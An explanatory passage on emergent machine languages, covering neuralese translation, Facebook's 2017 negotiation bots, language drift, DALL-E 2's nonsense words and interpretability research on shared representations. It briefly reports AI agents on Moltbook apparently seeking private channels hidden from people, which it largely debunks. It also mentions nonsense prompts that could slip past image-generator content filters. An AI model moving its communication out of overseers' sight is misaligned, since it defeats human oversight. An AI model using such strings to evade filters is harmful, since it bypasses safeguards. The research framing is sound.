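The codes that networks invent are not necessarily faster than human language, although machines in fiction, such as Samantha in *Her*, often give up human language because it is too slow. The linguist George Zipf documented that common words in human languages tend to be short. Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2019), in *Anti-efficient encoding in emergent communication*, looked for the same pattern in a signalling game with 1,000 abstract inputs. The most common input came up 13 per cent of the time, a thousand times as often as the rarest. The speaker could send up to 30 symbols, and the listener had to name the input.

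The networks gave the most common inputs the longest messages. With an alphabet of 40 symbols, about the size of a human one, the average message was 29.4 symbols long, weighted by how often each input occurred. The same average for the thousand most common English words is 3.68 letters. Typing at random would have produced an average of 21.3 symbols. Many messages repeated the same symbol over and over.

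Chaabouni and her colleagues traced the cause to the listener network. Even before training, long messages of this kind put it into more distinct states than short ones did, which made them easier to tell apart. A human speaker has to weigh clarity against effort, but the speaker network had no penalty for length. When the researchers added a small penalty for each symbol, the average length fell to 7.22 and common inputs got shorter messages, though fewer runs produced a working code. With a much larger penalty, none did. The experiment used recurrent networks, an older design than the transformer, so the numbers may not apply to current models. It is still a counterexample to the idea that machines left to themselves will settle on a compressed language, because these networks used shorter messages only when the researchers penalized length.

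### Neuralese and translation by matching beliefs

The agents described so far sent symbols from a fixed set. Other researchers let networks exchange vectors of numbers directly. In *Translating Neuralese*, Andreas, Dragan and Klein (2017) studied a game in which two cars that can't see each other have to cross an intersection without colliding. At each step, each car's network sends the other a list of 64 numbers. The numbers might give the car's position, or only signal when it enters the intersection, and nobody can tell which by looking at them. The researchers described the messages as an artificial language that "we might call 'neuralese'", which is where the word comes from.

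Translation programs usually learn from texts that exist in both languages, but there were no such texts for neuralese. A person and a network may also tell their partners different things in the same situation. Andreas and colleagues therefore compared messages by their effect on a listener. On their account, a message and an English phrase mean the same thing if they lead a listener to the same beliefs about the speaker's situation.

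To find the belief that a message produces, the method looks at how often the speaker sends it in each possible situation and applies Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence. It does the same for English phrases, using nearly 400 games that pairs of people had played and the more than 2,000 messages they exchanged. It then scores every phrase:

mismatch = average over contexts of KL( belief after the message ‖ belief after the phrase )

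KL, which also appears in the KL penalty, measures the distance between probabilities. The translation is the phrase with the lowest mismatch. Suppose, with invented figures, that a message makes the listener 90 per cent sure that the other car is north of the intersection and 10 per cent sure that it is south. A phrase that makes the listener 85 per cent sure of north and 15 per cent sure of south has a mismatch of about 0.01. A phrase that leaves the listener at 50 and 50 has a mismatch of about 0.37. The method would choose the first phrase, even if people said the second much more often in such situations.

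Andreas and colleagues rejected matching messages by the actions they lead to, because a translation can produce the right action through a false belief. In their example, one language has a name for each of three shapes, while the other has only "few" and "many", for the number of sides. The listener has to pull one lever if the shape is large and another if it is small. The one few-sided shape and the hexagon are large, and the other many-sided shape is small. Translating "hexagon" as "few" guarantees that the listener pulls the correct lever but makes it believe the shape has few sides, so a person who wants to know what a machine is communicating needs the translation "many".

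Matching beliefs also limits how much worse the listener can do. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the average mismatch is at most D, a listener that acts sensibly on its beliefs gets at most √(2D) less reward than one that knows the original language. When D is 0.01, this is about 0.14.

The method worked well in games about colours and pictures of birds. In the colour game, a simulated human listener did slightly better with translated neuralese than with messages from people. This suggests that the networks had found a better way to describe colours and that the translation preserved it.

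The driving game was much harder. Given a translated message and two possible situations, the simulated listener identified the right one 57 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. It reached 77 per cent with the original human messages, and networks reading each other's neuralese reached 85. Translation into English therefore lost most of what the messages conveyed about the cars. This is the closest these experiments come to a code people cannot translate, but the translation method was an early one. It could only choose among phrases that people had already used in the game, so it could not compose a new sentence when none of them fitted.

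The meaning of "neuralese" has since widened. In *Neuralese in plain English*, Baronchelli (2026) traces the word from the cars' messages to the forecast *AI 2027*, where it refers to a model's reasoning and memory, and to a 2026 Microsoft report that applies it to any AI reasoning or communication that is hidden from people or unintelligible to them. In this broadest sense, encrypted English would count. The original sense was narrower and did not imply that neuralese was impossible to translate, since the word came from a paper about how to translate it.

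### Research in 2025 and 2026

Work on emergent communication continues. *A Dynamic-Semantics Framework for Grounding Human Referring Expressions in Visual Perceptual Data* (2026) reports a consistent finding that the codes of neural agents often differ systematically from humanlike language, for example in compositionality and length, and describes closing the gap as an active research problem. *Searching for the Most Human-like Emergent Language* (2025) adjusts the settings of the game to find those that produce the most humanlike code. Some researchers hope to train language models on such codes before training them on a human language.

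*Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026) points out that researchers have concentrated on how agents refer to things around them and have barely asked whether an agent develops a symbol for itself.

The agents in this research usually still start without human language, which limits what the experiments can show about language models. In the game with the cup and the key, English has no advantage because every one-to-one code earns the same reward and the urns start with equal numbers of each ball. A pretrained model is more like a speaker whose urn for the key already contains thousands of balls marked "key". It can earn the full reward without changing its language. It would move away from English only if another code earned more, or if training let its usage drift without lowering the reward. Facebook's negotiating bots of 2017 were an early test of this, because they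 learned from human dialogues before they learned from each other.

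## Reports of secret AI languages in 2017 and 2022

In the summer of 2017, newspapers in several countries reported that Facebook had shut down two chatbots because they had invented their own language. In 2022, a similar story spread about DALL-E 2, an OpenAI image generator that seemed to respond to a hidden vocabulary of nonsense words. Both stories began with researchers' observations. The Facebook bots had drifted away from ordinary English, but the project continued, and nobody showed that their messages were impossible to translate. The evidence that DALL-E 2 had its own language was much weaker.

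### Bargaining over books, hats and balls

Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017), in *Deal or No Deal?*, set out to build bots that could bargain with people. In their game, two players see the same five to seven books, hats and balls and have to divide them. The whole pool is worth 10 points to each player, but the players value the items differently and can't see each other's values. If the pool is one book, one hat and three balls, for example, the book might be worth 6 to one player, the hat 4 and the balls nothing, while to the other the book is worth 3, the hat 1 and each ball 2. After exchanging messages, each player separately enters the split they think they agreed on, and both score zero if the entries differ.

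The researchers paid people to play the game online and collected 5,808 dialogues. In the first stage of training, a network learned to predict the words of these dialogues, as in language-model pretraining but on a much smaller scale. The resulting bot wrote fluent English, largely by copying. When it played against itself, 76 per cent of its messages were identical to messages in the human dialogues. It also gave in too easily. In the second stage, the researchers used reinforcement learning. The bot played about 4,000 practice games, and training made it more likely to repeat messages it had sent in high-scoring games.

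The points depend only on the final split, not on the quality of the English. Lewis and colleagues mention in a single sentence that updating both bots "led to divergence from human language". An odd message doesn't lower a bot's score if the partner reacts to it in a useful way, and a partner that is also learning can adjust to odd messages. Once both have adjusted, neither gains points by going back to English.

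The researchers therefore let only one bot learn. Its partner stayed fixed as the first-stage model, which had been trained only on human dialogues and couldn't pick up a private code. After every four updates from the game, they also gave the learning bot one update on the human dialogues. These measures kept it close to English. Its perplexity on human messages, roughly the number of equally likely words it chooses among at each step, rose only from 5.47 to 5.86, and that small rise may reflect different bargaining decisions rather than worse English. The bot became a much better negotiator without a private language, averaging 7.1 points to its partner's 4.2. Two first-stage bots had scored about 5.5 each.

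### From a blog post to a shutdown

The transcript that made the bots famous appeared in an article by Adrienne LaFrance in *The Atlantic* on 20 June 2017, also available as Nextgov's *What an AI's Non-Human Language Actually Looks Like* (2017). One bot, Bob, writes "i can i i everything else". The other, Alice, replies "balls have zero" followed by "to me" eight times. The paper does not include this transcript.

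Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, suggested that such repetition could indicate a quantity. According to Gizmodo, his example was saying "the" five times to ask for five copies of an item. Kahn (2026), in *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic*, likewise reads one of Bob's lines, which has three i's in a row, as a bid for three items. These readings are plausible for Bob, but nobody published a test of them. They fit Alice's lines poorly because the published game never has more than seven items.

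A Facebook spokesperson told LaFrance that conversations like this one sometimes still ended in a deal. Those deals would be stronger evidence of communication if Facebook had said how often they happened and whether the bots still agreed when someone scrambled their messages. Two bots that train together could also learn a habit, such as Alice always taking the hats, that produces deals regardless of what they write.

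LaFrance's first article on the subject, *An Artificial Intelligence Developed Its Own Non-Human Language*, quoted a Facebook report as saying that the agents "developed their own language for negotiating", so the newspapers did not make up the idea of a new language. The paper mentions the divergence but does not claim that the agents developed their own language. In The Register's *Facebook pulls plug on language-inventing chatbots?* (2017), the machine-learning researcher Zachary Lipton partly blamed overblown coverage on corporate laboratories that promote their results aggressively.

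The shutdown came into the story later. In mid-July, *Fast Company* published an account of the experiment, which the fact-checking site Snopes found free of doom-mongering. The next day, Elon Musk told a meeting of US governors that AI threatened the existence of civilization. By 1 August, the *Telegraph* had run the headline "Facebook shuts down robots after they invent their own language", the *Sun* had asked whether machines were taking over, and an Australian television channel had declared an "artificial intelligence emergency". According to The Drum's *BBC debunks spate of runaway AI scare stories in the media* (2017), the alarming British stories all originated from one Facebook blog post from June.

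Mike Lewis, the paper's first author, told Snopes, "There was no panic, and the project hasn't been shut down." His team wanted bots that could talk to people, so it had stopped some experiments and then used established techniques to reward correct English. Batra called the coverage "clickbaity" and irresponsible. In Business Standard's *Media coverage of Facebook AI malfunction irresponsible* (2017), he pointed out that researchers had studied agents that invent languages for decades, and that changing an experiment's parameters is not the same as unplugging an AI.

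Readers were already comparing the bots to science fiction before the worst headlines appeared. One of the first comments on Slashdot's *Facebook's AI Keeps Inventing Languages That Humans Can't Understand* (2017), a discussion page from 16 July, imagines the American defence department's AI starting to talk to the Russian one in their own language. Several others name Colossus and Guardian, and some mention HAL or Skynet, the military AI of the *Terminator* films. Like Facebook's Alice and Bob, Colossus and Guardian start with something people understand and move away from it. But they do so through mathematics beyond any human's knowledge, whereas Alice and Bob had a few words for dividing up hats. One reader asked a better question than most newspapers did, which was whether there was any evidence that the bots were conveying concepts and not just sending each other gibberish.

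The linguist Mark Liberman told LaFrance whether he thought the bots had a language, and posted his full answer on Language Log as *balls have zero to me to me to me to me* (2017). He thought the word "language" was acceptable in the loose sense of "machine language". He doubted that the system had the word, phrase and sentence structures of human languages, though he said there was too little information to tell. He called it a "PR stunt built on an experimental accident" and offered to bet a substantial sum that nothing directly derived from it would exist in ten years.

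News coverage of Batra's experiment may have influenced AI agents years later. In early 2026, posts on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, appeared to show agents asking for private channels where people couldn't read their messages. Batra told Kahn that this was "an echo of an echo of an echo", because the language models behind the agents had learned from science fiction and no doubt also from articles about his experiment. However, two of the three most widely shared screenshots led back to people marketing messaging apps for AI, and the third showed a post that did not exist.

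### Measuring language drift

The Facebook team never published measurements of the drifted language, so the best evidence about this kind of drift comes from *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (Lee, Cho and Kiela, 2019). Lee, Cho and Kiela chained two translation networks. The first translated a French sentence into an English message, and the second translated that message into German. Both networks had already learned to translate by training on transcripts of talks. The networks then trained together on descriptions of photographs, with a reward that depended only on the probability the second network assigned to the correct German sentence.

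The researchers had human translations of every sentence in all three languages, so they could check the intermediate message as well as the final translation. They used BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 that measures how closely the wording of a translation matches a human one.

| Training | English message | German result |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the talks | 27.18 | 16.30 |
| Only the second network learns | 27.18 | 22.37 |
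| Both learn, reward for German only | 12.38 | 24.51 |
| Both learn, added reward for plausible English | 21.63 | 26.88 |
| Both learn, added rewards for plausible English and for matching the photograph | 23.65 | 27.87 |

When both networks learned from the German reward alone, the English score fell by more than half. The messages contained strings such as "table table table", and one about an old man in a black jacket left out the word "man". The second network still wrote "mann" in German, so something else in the message must have conveyed that meaning.

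Some of the repetition arose because the first network had no incentive to end its messages. It tended to send the same token over and over until Lee and colleagues capped the length. The same cause may explain Alice's long run of "to me" and the rows of full stops at the end of Bob's lines.

One pair of networks also gave an English word a new meaning. The first network wrote "punk" in 15 of the 35 descriptions where the human translation had "child", and the second network correctly translated "a punk sitting" as a sitting child. Nothing in the training data linked "punk" with children, so the networks must have settled on this usage while training together. This is a small but clear case of machines inventing part of a code after learning a human language. The code is easy to translate by comparing the messages with the human versions.

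The table counts against the idea that machines drop human language because it holds them back. Letting the English drift raised the German score by only about two points over leaving the first network alone, and rewarding plausible English raised it further. Lee and colleagues suggest that the extra rewards limit the search to a smaller, more stable range of possible languages, which would make it easier for the two networks to stay coordinated.

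With both extra rewards, the first network's total reward for a message is

reward = log p(German | message) + β₁ · log p(message) + β₂ · log p(photograph | message)

The second term comes from a language model trained on ordinary English and has an effect similar to a KL penalty. On its own, it protects the form of the message better than the meaning. In the paper's example, "democracy is a political system" would satisfy this term even if the message was supposed to describe two elephants and a lion. Swaps like "punk" for "child" became less common with this term but did not disappear. The researchers saw none after they added the third term, which comes from a network that checks whether a description fits a photograph. Few tasks come with a photograph of what each message should mean, so this remedy is harder to apply to a general-purpose language model.

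The first claim of the machine-code scenario therefore holds for these systems when both networks learn together and the reward ignores readability. Under those conditions, networks that started with English stopped using it normally. The second claim holds in part, since "punk" was a new convention but almost all the material was still English. Neither experiment supports the third claim, that people can't translate the result.

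### DALL-E 2 and its nonsense words

DALL-E 2 makes pictures from written descriptions, but when asked to include text in a picture, it usually produced gibberish. In *Discovering the Hidden Vocabulary of DALLE-2*, Daras and Dimakis (2022) gave some of this gibberish back to the model as descriptions. A picture of two farmers talking about vegetables contained "Vicootes", which produced pictures of vegetables, and "Apoploe vesrreaitais", which produced pictures of birds. Gibberish from a picture of two whales talking about food produced pictures of seafood.

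They also combined the bird words with "Contarra ccetnxniams luryca tanniounons", a phrase from another picture of the farmers that seemed to mean bugs. When they put "eating" between the two phrases, some of the pictures showed birds eating bugs. If this worked reliably, it would suggest a language whose parts keep their meaning in new sentences, like the compositional codes of some earlier experiments.

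The strings did not work reliably. Daras and Dimakis report that the bug words gave bugs only about half the time, that the bird words sometimes gave flying insects, and that finding good examples took a lot of experimentation. They don't say how many strings they tried and discarded, which matters because a search through enough random strings will turn up a few that seem to fit. If one string in twenty matched its source picture by chance (an invented rate), a hundred attempts would yield about five impressive examples.

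Other people soon found that the meanings changed with the context. Benjamin Hilton, a researcher, added "3D render" to the bug words and got images of sea creatures and rocks, according to Vice's *Image-Generating AI Keeps Doing Weird Stuff We Don’t Understand*. HotHardware's *An Image Generation AI Created Its Own Secret Language* reports that he got grandmothers when he added "cartoons". His best guess was that the apparent meanings were due to random chance, though he acknowledged that the bird words looked a little like the Latin name of a species.

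The test in *Reading tea leaves*, a post on the blog AI Weirdness, is stronger evidence against a secret language because it includes a comparison with strings that should mean nothing. When asked for a list of common mammals, DALL-E produced a picture with a snail labelled "cnlomeno". When given that word as a prompt, it produced bowls of food and grand buildings. But "Wltlttf", a garbled string from an unrelated program, also produced a crisp and recognizable set of pictures. DALL-E has to draw something for any input, so a consistent response to a nonsense word is not evidence that the model has assigned it a meaning.

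The most likely explanation for the more stable words is how the model reads text. DALL-E 2 turns a description into a vector using CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with their captions. Daras and Dimakis conjecture that the vector for "Apoploe vesrreaitais" happens to be close to the one for "bird". *DALL·E 2’s Emergent Vocabulary* gives "apo", "plo" and "e" as one way the tokenizer might split "Apoploe". The Conversation notes that the word resembles Apodidae, the scientific name of the swift family. If bird names in the training captions often contained such pieces, the model would have learned to associate the pieces with birds without inventing anything.

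This remains a hypothesis for DALL-E 2, because outsiders could only send it descriptions and look at the pictures. Daras and Dimakis had searched for misspelled words from other languages and found none. A related idea can be tested on open models. *Morphological Addressing of Identity Basins in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) considers "Crungus", a made-up word that became famous in 2022 because several image generators drew much the same creature for it. The paper proposes that this happened because "cr" recalls "crush" and "crumble", "ung" recalls "fungus" and "dungeon", and "us" recalls Latin species names. If so, new words built from similar parts should give more coherent pictures than random strings of the same length.

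None of the three claims fits DALL-E 2 well. It never stopped using human language and still drew pictures from English descriptions. Its nonsense words probably got their effects from pieces of human words. They were not untranslatable either, since the discovery consisted of proposed translations, though these often failed. The model also broke ordinary rules of language when it interpreted English. Rassin, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2022) found in *DALLE-2 is Seeing Double* that it could draw both meanings of an ambiguous noun at once, or apply one word to two different objects in the picture.

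Daras and Dimakis had a stronger case when they warned about security. Filters that block harmful requests look for forbidden words, and a nonsense string that produces the same picture could get past them. Such a string would only have to work once, so this risk exists even if the strings don't form a language.

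## How training on human text shapes a model's internal representations

DALL-E 2's nonsense words probably worked because the model had learned from human captions. Language models learn from far more human text, and researchers can inspect the activations of many of them directly. These activations are lists of numbers, but many of the patterns in them track things that people have words for, mainly because tracking such things helps a model predict text.

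### What prediction rewards

In a hypothetical collection of restaurant reviews, half are favourable, and the last sentence always begins "I'll" and continues with either "definitely" or "never". The next word is "definitely" in 90% of the favourable reviews and "never" in 90% of the others. A model that does not track whether the reviewer enjoyed the meal can do no better than give each word a probability of 0.5, for an average loss of 0.69. Tracking this lets the model give the likelier word a probability of 0.9, which reduces the average loss to 0.33. Training therefore strengthens whatever in the network separates happy customers from unhappy ones, although nobody has labelled the reviews.

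More generally, the most a model can gain by tracking a new distinction is

saving = H(next token | what the model already tracks) − H(next token | the same information plus the distinction)

where H, the conditional entropy, is the lowest average loss that anyone could reach with that information. The saving is largest for distinctions that affect a lot of text, such as who is speaking, whether something has happened yet, or whether a person is angry. People write about these constantly. The distinction doesn't need a name, however. Scholars can sometimes identify an anonymous author from the frequency of words like "of" and "the", which writers hardly notice, and a model would gain from tracking that too.

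None of this forces the internal format to be words, because the loss depends only on the probabilities that come out at the end. Take a finished model, rotate every vector in its residual stream in the same way, and adjust the matrices that read from the stream and write to it. If h is the last vector in the stream, U the matrix that turns it into scores for the tokens, and R the rotation, then

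scores = U h = (U R⁻¹)(R h)

The numbers in the stream change completely without changing any prediction. In the signalling game with the cup and the key, 24 codes were tied for best. Here infinitely many are, and which one a model learns depends on its random starting parameters and the details of its training.

If the argument is right, distinctions that people draw clearly in writing should be prominent in the activations. Ponde, Agarwal and Banerjee (2026), in *Are You Thinking What I'm Thinking?*, tested this on GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, and BERT, an older Google model trained to fill in missing words. They ran 100 sentences of each kind of text through the models and divided the average distance between two kinds by the average distance within a kind. A ratio of 1 means no separation. In GPT-OSS-20B, the ratio was 1.41 for sentences about computer science and sentences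 from Shakespeare, 1.36 for sentences about two branches of computer science, and 1.01 for hateful tweets and other tweets, which even trained people often disagree about how to classify.

The argument predicts that ordering, but there are other possible reasons for it. The tweets all came from one collection about the 2020 US election, while the academic sentences came from several sources and differed in style as well as subject. An average distance over thousands of numbers can also hide a distinction that the model encodes in a single direction. The ratio therefore measures how prominent a distinction is, and a model with a ratio near 1 may still be able to recognize hate speech.

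### Word vectors and the logit lens

The best-known early evidence came from Word2Vec, a program that Google researchers released in 2013. It learned a vector for each word by predicting which words occur near each other. Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Xeno-Interpretability*, recall the standard example:

king − man + woman ≈ queen

If each vector had only two numbers, one for royalty and one for sex, "king" could be (1, 1), "man" (0, 1) and "woman" (0, −1). King − man + woman would then be (1, −1), which is where "queen" belongs. Real word vectors have hundreds of unlabeled numbers, and the difference between "man" and "woman" is a direction that involves many of them. The example also makes the result look slightly better than it was, because the usual test excluded the three input words as answers. Without that rule, the nearest word is often "king". Still, a network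 trained only on text had arranged words by relations that people recognize, and had stored those relations as geometry.

Word2Vec gave each word a single vector, so "bank" had the same vector whether it meant a riverbank or a financial institution. In later networks, a word's vector changes with its context, and researchers found that these vectors also contain information about grammar. In 2019, for example, Hewitt and Manning used a single linear transformation to recover a sentence's grammatical tree from such vectors.

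In 2020 the blogger nostalgebraist published the logit lens, a simple way to see what a transformer would predict at an intermediate layer. A model normally uses a matrix to convert the residual stream into a score, or logit, for each token only after the last layer. The stream has the same length at every layer, so the logit lens can apply that matrix earlier to show which token would come out if the model stopped there. Applied to "She unlocked the door with her", it would show at which layer "key" first gets the highest score.

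Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, used the logit lens to test whether a multilingual model works internally in English and translates only at the end. They studied Meta's Llama 2 models, whose training text was about 90 per cent English and only 0.13 per cent Chinese. A typical prompt gave four French words with their Chinese translations, followed by "fleur", which the model had to translate as "花". The researchers chose words that are a single token in both Chinese and English, so they could read off the probability of "花" and of "flower" at every layer.

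In the first 40 of the largest model's 80 layers, the lens gave nearly equal probabilities to all 32,000 tokens. From layer 41 to layer 70, the English word "flower" was more probable than the Chinese word, though neither the question nor the answer was in English. The Chinese word became more probable in the last ten layers. Results were similar for German, French and Russian, and for a fill-in-the-blank task. When the model only had to repeat a Chinese word, the probabilities of the Chinese and English versions rose together.

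To test whether Llama 2 thinks in English, Wendler and colleagues also measured how closely the stream pointed towards the vectors of output tokens in any language. On a scale where a typical token scores 100 per cent, the stream scored about 20 per cent until layer 70 and then rose to about 30. Much of the stream was unrelated to the choice of the next word and could hold information about the context or about which language the answer should be in. They propose that the middle layers work with concepts, and that the vector for the concept of a flower lies closer to "flower" than to "花" because the model was trained on far more English. The lens shows the nearest token, so it displays an English word even if the model has translated nothing into English.

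The same measurement shows that the logit lens captures little of the residual stream, because it misses any part that does not point towards an output token.

### Sparse autoencoders

Researchers needed a way to examine the rest of the stream without starting from the model's vocabulary. Reading the numbers one at a time doesn't work, because a single number usually responds to many unrelated things. The common explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has numbers by giving the features overlapping directions.

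A network can represent three features with two numbers, for instance, if the features' directions are 120 degrees apart. When only the first feature is active, at strength 1, the reading along its direction is 1 and the readings along the other two are −0.5. If the network sets negative readings to zero, these errors disappear. When the first two features are both active at strength 1, each reads 0.5 instead of 1, so the arrangement works well only if few features are active at once.

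Sparse autoencoders use this last condition to find the directions. The researchers first run the model on a large amount of text and record its activations at some layer. They then train a small separate network on the recordings. For an activation x, this network computes

f = ReLU(W_e x + b_e)

x̂ = W_d f + b_d

The first line, the encoder, turns the activation into a much longer list of feature strengths f. ReLU sets negative values to zero. The second line, the decoder, tries to rebuild the activation by adding up one fixed direction for each feature, multiplied by its strength. Training adjusts the two matrices W_e and W_d and the constants b_e and b_d to make

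‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ f_i

as small as possible. The first term is the error in the rebuilt activation. The second charges a price, set by λ, for every active feature, so the network learns to explain each activation with only a few. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Component Analysis*, complain that nobody has established how the resulting features relate to human concepts, or why the encoder should include a step like ReLU when the decoder has none.

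After training, the researchers find the texts on which a feature is strongest and try to describe what those texts have in common. They can test the description by raising or lowering that feature in f, decoding the result, substituting it for the original activation in the model, and observing how the output changes. The training formula includes no human concepts, so it is informative that many features are readable.

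Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three sparse autoencoders on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, which Anthropic was then selling to the public. The autoencoders had 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, of which fewer than 300 were active on a token on average. The most famous feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures, although the autoencoder had learned only from text. When the researchers raised its activation far above the normal range, Claude began to describe itself as the bridge. Other features responded to sycophantic praise, sarcastic praise, and expressions of sympathy such as "yeah, me too". At OpenAI, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, ran similar experiments on models including GPT-4 and tried a variant that keeps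 only a fixed number of the strongest features.

People picked the famous examples of features by hand, though Templeton and colleagues also ran automated checks on a wider sample. Larger autoencoders contained more dead features, which did not respond to anything in 10 million tokens. Pierucci and colleagues cite experiments on formal languages in which features matched understandable properties of the input but had little effect on what the model computed. The steering tests are therefore better evidence than the descriptions of features.

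### Features shared across languages

In 2025 Anthropic looked for features in Claude 3.5 Haiku that respond to the same idea in English, French and Chinese. Such a feature cannot simply be a stored English word. The researchers used a relative of the sparse autoencoder that breaks down what the layers compute into features and traces how the features influence each other. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) summarizes the main test, in which the researchers asked the model for the opposite of "small" in each language. The same core features for smallness and for opposites became active each time. Together they activated features for largeness, which the last layers turned into a word in the language of the question.

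Of the 27 features the researchers classed as multilingual, 20 were active in all three versions. Only 10 were influential enough to appear in the simplified diagrams of all three, so the details of the shared part varied between versions.

The researchers then changed one set of features at a time. When they replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms, taken from an English prompt, the model produced a synonym of "small" in whichever language it was working. Replacing the features for smallness with features for heat, again from an English prompt, gave the opposite of "hot" in each language. Swapping the features that track the language changed the language of the answer but not its meaning. These experiments are strong evidence that the operation, the word it applies to and the language are separate parts of the computation. However, the synonym features had to be about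 four times their normal strength before the model gave synonyms, and the researchers set them to six times.

One example could be a lucky choice, so they also measured how common shared features are. They collected paragraphs on many subjects, had Claude translate them into French and Chinese, and recorded which features became active anywhere in each version. For each pair of languages and each layer, they computed

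overlap = features active in both versions / features active in at least one

If 200 features are active in the English version, 180 in the French, and 120 in both, then 260 are active in at least one, and the overlap is 120 / 260, or 0.46. Unrelated paragraphs would also share some features, such as ones for punctuation, so the researchers computed the same figure for unrelated pairs as a baseline.

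Overlap was low in the first and last layers and higher in the middle, which fits the three stages that Wendler and colleagues had seen in Llama 2. Anthropic reported that Claude 3.5 Haiku shared more than twice the proportion of its features between languages as a smaller model did. The increase was especially large for pairs that do not share an alphabet, English and Chinese and French and Chinese. If more capable models were moving towards a private code for each task or language, the proportion should have fallen.

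The shared features for largeness still had a stronger direct effect on the English word "large" than on its translations, which depended more on additional language-specific features. Anthropic's researchers describe English as the default output of a multilingual representation. Wendler and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by a different method.

Jermyn and Gurnee (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, later noticed that the overlap measure rose with the length of the text. This could mean that the model builds up a fuller understanding as it reads, or that longer texts activate more irrelevant features. To find out, they compared single sentences from matching English and French paragraphs. The last sentences had more overlap than the first, even though they were not longer on average. In unrelated paragraphs, the last sentences had less overlap than the first. Features that become more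 specific to the content as the text goes on would produce this pattern, but irrelevant features would not. Jermyn and Gurnee present these results as preliminary.

### Whether different models converge

The evidence so far concerns one model at a time. If independently trained models arrived at the same representations, the choice of code would be less arbitrary than the rotation argument suggests. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that neural networks with different training data and different tasks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only shadows of real objects. Pictures and texts are the shadows, and the events that caused them are the objects.

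Researchers compare two models by checking which inputs each model places close together. They don't compare the models' numbers directly, because identical representations would look unrelated if one were rotated. For a captioned photograph of a beach, they might list the ten photographs that a vision model places nearest to it and the ten captions that a language model places nearest to its caption. If three of the photographs match captions on the other list, the overlap is 0.3. The mutual nearest-neighbour score is the average overlap across all photographs.

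Among 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks had more similar representations. In a comparison using photographs and captions from Wikipedia, better language models also had representations closer to those of vision models, even though many of the models had learned from only text or only images. Huh and colleagues suggest three reasons. Fewer representations work for a network that has to solve more tasks, and a larger network is more likely to find the best of them. Networks are also biased towards simple solutions, and this bias strengthens with size, which narrows the options further. They acknowledge that the similarity has a limit because different senses capture different information, as when touch conveys an object's shape but not its colour.

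*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that model size had distorted part of this evidence. Some measures, including centered kernel alignment (CKA), compare the whole pattern of similarities among all inputs. When an activation contains many numbers and the sample of inputs is small, CKA is well above zero even for unrelated representations, so wider models look more alike. Depth also distorts the results. Researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, so deeper models have more chances of a good match by luck.

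Gröger and colleagues corrected for both by shuffling the data. They paired the images with the wrong captions many times and repeated the whole procedure each time, including the search for the best layers. This showed how high a score chance could produce. They then rescaled the real score so that the chance threshold τ became zero and a perfect score stayed at its maximum:

calibrated score = max( (observed score − τ) / (maximum score − τ), 0 )

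If the observed score is 0.40, the threshold 0.25 and the maximum 1, the calibrated score is 0.20.

Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model, using 1,024 images and captions. The correlation between CKA and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, and the scores no longer rose systematically with size. For the nearest-neighbour score, the correlation stayed near 0.85. That measure was much less open to distortion, since two unrelated models would share only 10 in 1,023 neighbours by chance. The models' representations matched in which inputs were neighbours but not in how far apart those neighbours were. Gröger and colleagues call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's student, and regard it as a refinement of the original claim, not a refutation.

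Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) soon disputed the loss of global agreement in *From Plato to Aristotle*. They showed that correcting the best match over all layers can itself remove a trend. For one family of models, the correction changed the correlation with model size from 0.68 to −0.85. When they compared fixed layers, at the middle or the end, the trend kept its direction, so they consider global convergence an open question.

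*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that convergence extends to global structure if one compares a skeleton of links that connects all the inputs and ignores exact distances. But Shi and colleagues found that about 88 per cent of the links shared by two models' skeletons join an input to its nearest neighbour, so this comparison mostly repeats the local result.

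In *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, Wu and Khosla (2026) compared 16 language models and found an overall agreement of about 0.53 in how the models rank the distances between sentences, but only about 0.10 among the closest neighbours. Despite appearances, this does not contradict Gröger and colleagues, who studied whether agreement between vision and language models grows with ability, while Wu and Khosla studied whether two language models agree more overall or among close neighbours. The low local figure also fits the finding that models share neighbours without sharing distances.

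Wu and Khosla provide more direct evidence about human text. They replaced ordinary sentences with lists of words, or with nonsense words arranged in grammatical sentences, and found that the representations of different models became less alike. The models' representations are most alike on the kind of material that people write.

Some of the similarity does not come from learning. According to *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), language models with random parameters had a CKA of 0.864 with each other, compared with 0.612 for trained ones. Shared architecture can evidently make two networks look alike before training. Gröger and colleagues found that CKA is among the measures that are inflated, so the exact figures deserve some caution, but a high score clearly does not prove shared knowledge. Convergence also does not guarantee that people can understand the result. As Pierucci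 and colleagues point out, two models could converge on a distinction for which humans have no concept.

### A derivation and its starting assumption

Liu and colleagues derive a formula in which a language model's activations are approximately a mixture of human-interpretable variables. This would nearly settle whether training on human text gives models human-interpretable representations if it followed from next-token prediction alone, but the derivation also depends on other assumptions.

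The derivation begins with an assumption about where text comes from. A set of hidden variables z, such as tense, topic and sentiment, takes certain values, and these determine the probabilities of both the context x and the next token y:

p(x, y) = Σ_z p(x | z) p(y | z) p(z)

The model computes its prediction from its final vector f(x) and a learned vector g(y) for each token. For any two tokens, the logarithm of their relative probability is therefore a simple product:

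log p(y₁ | x) − log p(y₀ | x) = f(x) · ( g(y₁) − g(y₀) )

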